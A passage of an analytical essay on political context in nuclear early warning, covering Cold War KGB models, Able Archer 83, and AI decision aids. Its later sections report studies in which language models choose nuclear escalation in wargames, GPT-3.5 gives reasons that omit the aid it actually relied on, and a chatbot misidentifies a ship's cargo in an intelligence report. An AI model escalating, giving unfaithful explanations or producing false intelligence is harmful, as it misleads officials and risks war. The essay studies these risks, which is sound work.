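The speed of the exchange also matters. If *g* is 0.9, three rounds of precautions bring the multiplier to 3.0, a little over half its final value. Leaders have time to notice the pattern and talk if each round takes a day, but the same three rounds take three hours if software on both sides revises its estimates hourly. CSIS's *When is More Actually Less?*, an article summary from a Washington research institute, warns that new sensors and AI tools may intensify escalation between nuclear-armed states, although better information has traditionally made crises safer.

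Nobody has measured *g* for any pair of governments, and it probably changes during a crisis. Leaders may react strongly at first and then hold back when they see where the exchange is heading. Schelling showed that *g* could even be negative. An adversary on alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences, and a government might therefore raise its standard of evidence.

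He also thought the danger could deter Soviet leaders. If they knew that a crisis could lead to war even if nobody intended it, they had a reason not to start one. A government that never reacted to tension would lose some of this deterrence.

### How the KGB scored the danger of attack

The Soviet Union tried to use political, military and economic context to warn of nuclear attack. The KGB, its main intelligence service, had a computer model called VRYAN and a related intelligence-gathering programme called RYAN. RYAN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the V in VRYAN stands for "surprise".

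The Advisory Board reported that the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to detect when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. About 200 employees entered data. The database had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. These elements reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

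The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and measured the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts thought their country would be safe from a first strike at 60, and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage in the Board's report, a pre-emptive Soviet attack would follow within weeks. However, the Board found no sign that the score was part of any military plan. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received monthly reports, but the Board could not tell how much the score influenced it.

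VRYAN estimated relative power and inferred danger from it, on the premise that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore move the score toward the danger line even if American policy had not changed. The Board suspected that the score's apparent precision appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers.

RYAN began in 1981, when KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers to look for signs of preparations for a first strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme using files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. A catalogue from 1984 lists 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Officers were to watch the White House car park, the stocks in blood banks and the treatment of important documents at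 the US National Archives. They also looked for a mass slaughter of cattle, apparently because the Warsaw Pact expected to slaughter its own cattle before a war.

A long list of indicators will produce alarming signs by chance. In 1986 the East Germans said they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each of those had a 1% chance of looking abnormal in a peaceful month, there would be a 90% chance of at least one alarming sign that month. Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that either service had given the indicators numerical weights or decided how many would signal an attack.

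The incentives made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. In the model's terms, the KGB was reacting to its own earlier fears as well as to the West, so the loop did not need an adversary. Some senior officers recognised the danger. In 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote that someone had to keep checking whether developments amounted to a crisis.

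The choice of indicators also depended on a theory of how a war would begin. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) links RYAN to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. That attack took weeks of visible preparation, but about a third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and could have struck with few of the listed signs appearing first.

Soviet forces became quicker to launch in these years. According to the Board, submarines on duty before 1980 had to be able to fire within four hours, and by some point between 1982 and 1985 they could fire within 20 minutes. If American analysts had noticed the change without knowing the reason, it could have looked like preparation for a first strike.

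### How dangerous was Able Archer 83?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. NATO ran the exercise every year, but this one had some new features, including American aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

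Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November, Moscow sent its intelligence stations urgent telegrams that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. The telegrams implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert but advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought this reduced the risk, but noted that the officers involved had acted on instinct. Nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. In the model's terms, American *g* was close to zero that week, largely by luck.

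Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The Board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983. It criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, in which analysts had judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In *Apocalypse Averted*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2021) argued that newly released documents showed an even closer call than historians had known. Intelligence that the US government released in 2021 indicates that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

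In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) argues that the near-miss is a myth. He traces most of the evidence for it to Gordievsky, who told the story in four books. He found nothing to support it in the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. Russian memoirs do not mention the exercise, though they describe the shooting down of the Korean airliner that September as a grave danger. Miles also argues that RYAN was still a "fledgling research and development project" in 1983 and could not have sounded an alarm. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985.

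Benjamin Fischer, who wrote the CIA's 1997 study of the scare, has changed his emphasis. The study's conclusion is titled "The War Scare Was for Real", but after reading the Stasi files, Fischer wrote that Gordievsky's telegrams had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all. He now describes the Soviets as nervous but not "shaking in their boots". In 1981 Andropov had privately told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one.

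Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week. It is not conclusive, because many Soviet records are still secret and Andropov, then the Soviet leader, was in hospital, where conversations may not have been recorded. The case is also less informative about the air units. A spiral can start between military commands even if the leaders on both sides are calm, so the Soviet alert was dangerous if American forces were likely to respond to it.

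The role of the computer model, VRYAN, is even less certain. The Board describes monthly reports to the Politburo, but the Stasi files show that the KGB was still having trouble getting reliable computers and software, so VRYAN may have worked less well than the Board's sources believed.

The Board's most useful recommendation holds whoever is right. It said analysts should have described three explanations for Soviet behaviour: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and sincere fear. They should then have estimated how likely each was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would cause. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought sincere fear unlikely, but it was the most dangerous explanation to ignore. A reassuring message has little downside, so even a small chance that the adversary is frightened can justify sending one.

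### False and staged context

Political context is often easier to fake than a sensor reading. The United States may have unintentionally given the Soviets misleading context in the 1980s. The KGB was asking its spies for evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack, and the FBI told the Advisory Board that American agencies had given some double agents material that the Soviets could have read as such evidence.

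Forged evidence can now reach officials through social media, without a spy to deliver it. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) reports on a workshop about how posts and "deepfakes", realistic forged recordings, might affect nuclear warning. A forged video could appear to show missiles moving or a head of state ordering an attack. The participants assumed that no commander would act on social media alone, but thought a post might "tip" an assessment from no attack to a possible one. This could matter most to countries with few sensors. North Korea, for instance, has no long-range warning sensors, but its officials have access to social media.

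In the earlier example, one radar alarm during a crisis gave a 50% chance of attack. If analysts believed a forged video and raised their odds of an attack tenfold, the figure would rise to 91%. A public forgery could also frighten both governments at once. If it gave each the same initial shock, the multiplier in the simple model would become 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 10 instead of 5.3 when *g* is 0.9.

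Schelling noted a related danger that the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns had studied. A third party could provoke a war between two suspicious countries with an act whose source neither could confidently identify. Software that gathers political news from open sources would give that third party another way to influence both sides.

Governments also make threatening public statements for effect. In October 2022, Russian officials claimed for six days that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. American officials feared that Russia was creating a pretext to use a nuclear weapon. CSIS's *Six Days in October* lists five plausible explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, sincere belief, a message to the Russian public, and a distraction. It describes a veiled threat as one of the weaker explanations, partly because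 American officials saw no unusual movements of Russian nuclear forces.

A decision aid that counted these statements as evidence of an attack would need a likelihood ratio for them, and each explanation implies a different ratio. Raising the prior probability of an attack in response to a bluff would also make the bluff more dangerous, because a false alarm would then be more believable. The United States responded with public statements, private messages and diplomacy through India and China. Moving its own forces could have confirmed Russian fears, if those fears were sincere.

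### Hotlines, notices and summits

The loop can also amplify reassurance, and in the simple model the multiplier is the same as for alarm. If a summit leads A to stand down some of its bombers, B has less to fear and may stand down some of its own.

Washington and Moscow built several channels for reassurance after the Cuban missile crisis. They opened a direct teletype link, the hotline, in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. From 1989 they also had to give two weeks' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year.

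A summit lowers the prior for every alarm, including one caused by a real attack, whereas a launch notice explains only the rocket it describes. If rocket tests caused half of the radar's false alarms in the worked example, and notices covered every test, the crew would have half as many false alarms to worry about. But an alarm without a notice would then be stronger evidence of an attack, implying a 67% chance in a crisis instead of 50%. A notice that fails to reach the crew, as in Russia in 1995, could therefore be more dangerous once crews rely on notices.

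Reassurance also works only if the recipient is willing to accept it. KGB and East German spies inside NATO learned that its crisis procedures were designed to warn of a Warsaw Pact attack. Their services decided that the same procedures could help NATO prepare an attack of its own. RYAN reports continued until April 1989, and one from 1987 covered NATO's plan to eliminate nuclear missiles under a title about indicators of a sudden attack.

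Schelling thought it was more convincing to let an adversary see for itself. He supported inspection against surprise attack, and suggested that a richer country might even pay to improve its adversary's warning system. If the adversary could detect a real attack more reliably, it would have less reason to act on weak evidence.

### When context calms a crisis and when it inflames one

| | Context tends to calm | Context tends to inflame |
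|---|---|---|
| Adversary's alert | Analysts consider their own side's recent moves | Analysts treat it as independent evidence |
| Political indicators | Reassuring signs count and old signs expire | Officers report only alarming signs |
| Public claims | Officials can check them before acting | A forged or ambiguous claim changes the score at once |
| Response to a higher prior | Extra checks and messages to the adversary | Visible preparations or a lower standard of proof |
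| Pace | Leaders can talk between moves | Each side reacts before they can talk |

A higher score from a decision aid makes the next false alarm more believable, which is dangerous even if the adversary never learns about the score. The change in score cannot frighten the adversary until someone acts on it.

One government can slow a spiral without the other's agreement. If the two sides respond at different rates, *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub>, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − *g*<sub>A</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub>). When both rates are 0.9, the multiplier is 5.3. If A alone reduces its rate to 0.2, the multiplier falls to 1.2, even though B's rate is still 0.9. But A will also react less to B's alert if B really is preparing to attack.

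## AI systems that combine sensor data with intelligence, and how they behave in tests

The KGB needed about 200 people to enter facts about politics, armies and economies into its computer model. Software can now read intelligence reports directly and combine them with radar and satellite data in seconds. NORAD's two-out-of-three formula at least gave strategic intelligence a fixed weight, whereas a program that learns its own rules may give it a weight that nobody chose.

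People use the term "AI" for two different kinds of missile-warning software. A track classifier judges what an object is from its speed, shape or heat. Fusion software combines these readings with other material, which may include intelligence reports, so it can take in political context.

### Track classifiers

According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning track classifier for the US Space Force in 2024. The software derived its rules from examples instead of following rules that programmers had written. It used an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object was a missile, so that operators would have fewer false tracks.

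Agahi's November 2026 account describes the project as still in development. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that Northrop announced a missile-defence partnership with the AI company Camgian in July 2026. Interceptors are scarce and expensive, so missile-defence operators must decide quickly when and where to use them.

In 1980 the American system already matched satellite signals against recorded missile signatures, a comparison that Agahi lists among the jobs AI could do. A classifier trained on enough examples might have recognised the falling rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar tracked in 1979. It would not have helped in June 1980, because the faulty circuit corrupted messages and there were no tracks to classify. For such cases Agahi suggests a separate tool that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings, which can indicate broken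 equipment.

In the Norwegian alarm of 1995, a perfect classifier would have identified a large rocket, but the Russian crew would still have had to find out who had launched it and why.

### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, wants software that does more than classify tracks. In September 2026 it invited bids for a program to track space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. It would link them automatically to find patterns and predict threats "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". DIU's main requirements are:

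- Data must reach the operators' screens within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two.
- Each alert must carry a confidence score.
- The software must show its reasoning and the provenance of its data, meaning where each piece came from.
- It must help to attribute events to particular adversaries, weapons or patterns of behaviour.
- It must serve people through visual displays and other machines through direct links.

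DIU allows for three ways of using the alerts. An analyst could help handle each one, a person could supervise the process and step in when necessary, or the process could be automated. In the automated version, an alert could trigger further steps in a command system before anyone had read it.

DIU does not specify how the software should weigh context. A bidder could let a political report raise the confidence score of a radar track, keep the two separate, or train a model that combines them in a way nobody can explain. The provenance requirement would help prevent double counting, because officers who can see that a score already includes a crisis warning are less likely to add the crisis again. But a list of sources does not show how much each one affected the score. Two alerts could cite the same radar and intelligence report even if one depended almost entirely on the radar and the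 other on the report.

The five-second limit would save less than half a minute, because computers took only 30 seconds over this step in Marsh's timeline. That saving could matter for a missile launched from a nearby submarine. It matters much less for a land-based missile, and an officer who wanted to know why a score had jumped could easily spend more than 30 seconds trying to find out.

DIU's request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear attack specifically. American forces already use similar tools to choose targets. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that in the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources and flagged possible targets for commanders. Commanders can check a proposed target against later photographs or another source, and they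 can often postpone a strike, but officers judging a missile alarm have little time to check or wait.

### Training on attacks that never happened

Engineers can train a track classifier on real launches, because governments and companies launch rockets and test missiles every year. Software that judges whether a nuclear attack has begun has no such examples, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. There is therefore no record of the political news that came before one, or of how the news and the sensor readings looked together.

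A program trained only on the real record could score perfectly by always answering that no attack was under way, in effect learning a prior probability of zero for an attack.

Engineers can fill the gap with invented examples, and DIU counts the ability to generate synthetic data and simulations in a bidder's favour. But someone has to decide what happens before a simulated attack. If every simulated war follows weeks of rising tension, the software will learn that attacks follow tension, as operators did in the scripted exercises that Nuño and Standley criticised. That pattern reflects the scenario writers' theory of how wars begin, and the simulated data cannot be used to test whether the theory is right.

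Invented examples can also make a confidence score badly misleading. Suppose engineers train the software on half-hour periods, half of them with an attack and half without, so that it sees plenty of both. The software has then learned a prior of 50%. When the radar from the earlier worked example gives an alarm, with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the software will display a 99.99% chance of attack. To get the right figure, engineers have to correct the odds:

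correct odds = displayed odds × (real prior odds ÷ prior odds in the training data)

With the calm prior of 1 in 10 million, the displayed 99.99% becomes 0.1%. With the crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, it becomes 50%. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires the prior, which nobody can measure. If the engineers leave the prior out, the software will behave as if the chance of an attack were 50% every half-hour, even though no one intended to build in a political judgment.

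Programs with hand-written rules do not need training examples. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that such programs have run airliner autopilots, parts of nuclear power plants and some nuclear-weapons operations for decades. They are reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow their existing rules. The Thule radar had this problem within five days of operation because its designers had not accounted for the moon.

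An adversary can construct data that cause a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, to misidentify something with high confidence, or can tamper with the data used to train it. This is a problem for DIU, which favours bidders who can keep retraining the software while it is in use. If an enemy caused false alarms in advance, as Nuño and Standley feared, software that retrained itself on them would become less responsive to later alarms, just as the operators would.

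Horowitz and colleagues also expected automation to have benefits, including more time for leaders to decide. But they considered learning systems "not sufficiently mature to operate independent of human control" in nuclear operations, and thought cautious governments were unlikely to be early adopters. DIU's willingness to consider automated processes for missile threats suggests that some of this caution has gone.

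### How deadlines and wording change what language models choose

Software that reads intelligence reports would probably rely on a language model, the kind of AI that answers questions in ordinary prose. Researchers have tested such models in many simulated crises, but most of these experiments give the model the facts and test which response it chooses, rather than whether it can judge if an alarm is real.

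In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level at least once.

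| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three events. Gemini chose full-scale war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. The results in the other columns are harder to dismiss. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. However, the design may have encouraged escalation, because a nuclear strike could win a game outright, which real leaders could hardly count on.

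The second experiment is much larger and has no opponent. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country received the advice. They also added sentences to some versions saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

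Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to make a small model, Mistral-7B, less aggressive. The model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and they scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They then added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions, which were about 1,800 words long. In other runs, they lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are.

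| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended scenario to one with a deadline (Payne) | Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| State receiving advice, from the United States to North Korea (Jensen and colleagues) | Answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, all models | 10% | 31% |
| Added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike (Jensen and colleagues) | The same, for DeepSeek, the model most affected | – | 8.3 points higher |
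| Added request to think about de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 2.76 |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.37 | 3.33 |

The effect of wording varied. The sentences about survival and a strategic strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, DeepSeek and two others whose rates rose by about four percentage points. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8%, while the request to think about de-escalation lowered it by 57%. A tester could not have guessed these differences from the wording. GPT-5.2 changed much more than the other two models between Payne's open-ended and deadline games, but Payne warns that the two sets of games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain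 the whole change.

The effect of the country's name matters more for a warning system. Jensen and colleagues wrote the scenarios without reference to present alliances, so two versions differed only in the name. The models still used political knowledge that the scenarios had not supplied. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. But it means that engineers cannot keep politics out of a language model simply by withholding intelligence reports. If a model is told that a missile came from North Korea, it already has political context, and its designers have not set the amount or weight of that context.

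The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different.

Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might have reduced this problem. In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, a lower temperature narrowed the range of scores and lowered the average. But a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

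Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because simple changes can control the models' behaviour. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, which makes the result more impressive, though they tested only one. An operator who can halve a model's aggression with one sentence can presumably also raise it by accident with another. Their measure also leaves out whether a country achieved its aims. In a warning system, an instruction to favour de-escalation would be a poor safeguard if it made the software play down real attacks as readily as false alarms.

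These experiments leave out the most natural response to a doubtful alarm, checking it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that models could not ask for more information in their scenarios. When they added "None of the above" to a sample, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. The researchers also had no expert answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether people would have done better. Several of them work for Scale AI, which according to Peck is developing AI for missile defence with the arms manufacturer BAE. Their findings apply to the model versions they tested, and developers release new ones every few months.

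Payne's games offer some evidence of how well models judge an adversary, because each model had to predict its opponent's next move. In open-ended games the predictions were fairly good. On a scale that ran to 1,000, Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The predictions failed when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another, Gemini noted that the pattern of empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted another threat.

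Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, and a language model that estimates a prior from an adversary's past behaviour could fail in the same way. The random accidents in Payne's games are more like a false alarm, because the opponent saw an extreme action without being told it was accidental. But both accidents that led to full-scale war happened on the final turn, so the opponent had no chance to assess whether the action was deliberate.

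### When an AI aid contradicts the sensor data

A small survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis came much closer to Petrov's problem. It tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's assessment over contrary evidence. Each of the 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

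Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI model trained on military data, but that the experimenter had written. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so those with this aid could judge how reliable it was. The aid performed well every time for one group and gave another group one plainly excessive warning. A third group had no aid.

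In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the aid reported a 67% chance of attack and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Share who launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI aid | 8.8% |
| AI aid that had always performed well | 31.4% |
| AI aid that had already failed once | 9.1% |

The aid had no information beyond the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves. Trusting it was still somewhat reasonable, since a program might notice a pattern that a hurried reader would miss, but four successes are a short record. Someone with no prior opinion of the aid should put the probability that it is right next time at about 5 in 6 after four successes, and 4 in 6 after three successes and a failure. The share of participants who launched fell much further than that. Seeing a false warning seems to have reminded people that the aid could be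 wrong in the way that mattered, and they went back to reading the indicators.

Participants also typically switched to a first strike when they thought an attack was about 61% likely. By the threshold formula used earlier, this implies that they considered a mistaken nuclear strike only 1.6 times as bad as failing to act against a real attack. A first strike, unlike retaliation, might prevent an attack, so their threshold could reasonably be lower than the illustrative 99% for a launch on warning. But 61% still seems remarkably low for starting a nuclear war.

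These results are tentative. The groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so the gap between the first two rows is about eight people. More than two-thirds of participants said they had no significant expertise, and none faced the consequences of a real launch. Trained officers might check more carefully, or they might trust an aid more after working with it for years without seeing it fail. No group received the same advice from a person, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to an adviser.

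The same experiment also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in place of the participants, with ten runs for each group. Without the aid, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the aid that had always performed well, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 cited the early-warning indicators as the reason and did not mention the aid. Fusion software that reads the output of other programs could pass on an error in the same way. If its explanation left out the other program, as GPT-3.5's left out the aid, one mistaken assessment would look like two that agreed. DIU's requirement for transparent reasoning would not prevent this if the displayed reasons were not the ones that produced the score.

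### The report on the Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a real case of this kind, citing four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were in the air.

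Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with AI. The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had originated with Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

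No sensor raised an alarm in this case, but the error was in judging what the ship carried, not in choosing how to respond. If the cargo had been what the report claimed, a plan to intercept the ship might have been defensible. A report like this could also raise the prior probability of a threat in a warning system. Its readers might have mistaken the mix of public and secret material for agreement between independent sources, although a single chatbot had drawn the conclusion.

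A reader who had seen the chatbot's answer in its original form, rather than in the standard format, might have asked for the manifest. Lillis and Cohen report that American agencies have no common standard for verifying what such tools produce. One source told them the error was not an isolated one. Older intelligence officials said AI had increased the pressure to publish quickly, and several sources thought young analysts were more likely to trust AI uncritically.

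Research on ordinary users fits these complaints. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The article also describes a Princeton paper, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence in what they already believed. An analyst who expects an attack could therefore sway a chatbot's assessment by how they phrase the question, then treat the answer as a second opinion.

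The officials who stopped the boarding had time to investigate, because a ship takes hours or days to get anywhere. They also had a document they could trace to its author. The same error in a continuously updated threat score would be harder to find in the minutes after a missile alarm.

### How to test the judgement of an alarm

The survey experiment and the ship incident are directly relevant to how people judge a machine's assessment, while the benchmark and the wargames mostly concern what a model would advise afterwards. None of them changes only the political news while keeping the sensor reading the same, which is the test that would show how a model uses context.

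Nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear attack, but such a test can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The testers would tell the model which prior to use for a calm day and which for a crisis day. They would then give it a weak or a strong radar alarm and state that the radar is equally prone to false alarms on both days. With the priors from the worked example, and likelihood ratios of 100 for the weak alarm and 10,000 for the strong one, a consistent model should give these answers.

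| | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Crisis | 1% | 50% |

In both columns, the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. If a model gave 10% for the weak alarm in a crisis, it would be counting the crisis twice, treating the alarm as evidence about eleven times as strong as it is.

Testers could then replace the stated priors with news reports and measure how much a summit, an ultimatum or a change in the adversary's name affects the model's assessment. They would need to repeat each question and vary its wording, as Jensen and colleagues recommend, because a single answer reveals little about a model. Officers could take the same test with and without the model's score, and the difference would show how often they adjust for a crisis that the score already takes into account.

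## Rules for admitting political context into a warning system

Anyone who builds a decision aid for missile warning must decide how political context will affect its score. Recent policy papers agree that context matters and that machines judge it poorly, but few say how the software should handle it.

Bläsius and Siekmann argue that even a machine has to consider the political situation when it assesses an alarm, because the sensor data are uncertain. But they say political knowledge is also uncertain, vague and incomplete, so the machine can only give a statistical probability. They think that AI can help with political assessment and reconnaissance, but that no computer should make the final decision to strike back. Agahi worries more about the context a machine lacks, because an assessment that omits important information could still influence officials.

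This gap may be hard to close, according to a paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) that is mainly about non-nuclear military AI. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it may fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data, and that every nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved.

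How far a summit or an ultimatum should move the score is still an open question. The table shows the results of applying six possible rules to the radar alarm from the worked example, which has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The prior is 1 in 10 million in calm times and 1 in 10,000 in a crisis. Rules that keep politics out of the score use a fixed prior of 1 in 300,000, about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

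| Rule | Calm | Crisis | Crisis with ten times as many false alarms | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 0.1% | 50% | 9% | Bayes' rule, as in the CIA's trials |
| Sensors only | 3% | 3% | 0.3% | Similar to dual phenomenology |
| Separate displays | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 1,000 | Construction based on Zlotnick's advice to analysts |
| Context may only lower the score | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% | Construction based on an idea of Sankaran's |
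| Prior capped at 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 1% | Construction |
| Context only orders checks | 3% | 3%, with extra checks | 0.3%, with extra checks | Construction |

The rules marked as constructions are hypothetical, not published proposals. The figures for a crisis with extra false alarms assume that somebody has entered the increase into the software. Otherwise, its scores would be the same as in an ordinary crisis.

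### Full weighting

If the priors are right, giving political context full weight makes a decision aid less likely to accept a false alarm or reject a real attack. When an independent satellite also reports an attack, the score rises to 99% in a crisis but only 9% in calm times. Under every other rule that produces a score, the same evidence would leave the score below the illustrative launch threshold of 99%.

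If the priors are wrong, the same rule makes both errors more likely. Analysts who set the crisis prior ten times too high would raise the 50% estimate to 91%. If they missed an adversary's secret preparations, the system would give a real surprise attack a probability of 0.1%.

An adversary could influence the score without touching a sensor by acting friendly before an attack, and a third party could do so by forging evidence of a threat. Outdated information is also a danger. On the first day of the 2026 war, American forces bombed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the likely cause was outdated data in an AI-assisted targeting system. The supplier, Palantir, has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making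 a recommendation. Officers can't check an old entry about a government's intentions against a new photograph, as they could with an entry about a building.

Officers would have to trust the source of the prior, which might be another machine. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) discusses software that would forecast a nuclear attack from troop movements, supply lines and communications. Participants in workshops held by the Stockholm institute doubted that a government would strike first on such a forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for firmer evidence, such as a sensor warning. Rautenbach is less confident that leaders would wait, because people may be impatient in a crisis or come to trust the machine almost completely, and because waiting would defeat the purpose of the forecast.

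Under full weighting, the wait might also protect less than it seems to. If the forecast put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 for each half-hour, a single radar alarm would raise the score to 99%. The radar would have a 6% chance of producing a false alarm during a thirteen-day crisis, and leaders could easily mistake that alarm for proof that the forecast was right.

### Sensors only

A sensors-only aid scores this alarm at 3% on both days, which is about thirty times too high in calm times and much too low in a crisis. If an independent satellite agrees, the score rises to 77% on both days, when it should be 9% in calm times and 99% in a crisis. Compared with accurate full weighting, the sensors-only rule makes officers more likely to believe a false alarm in calm times and to doubt a real attack in a crisis.

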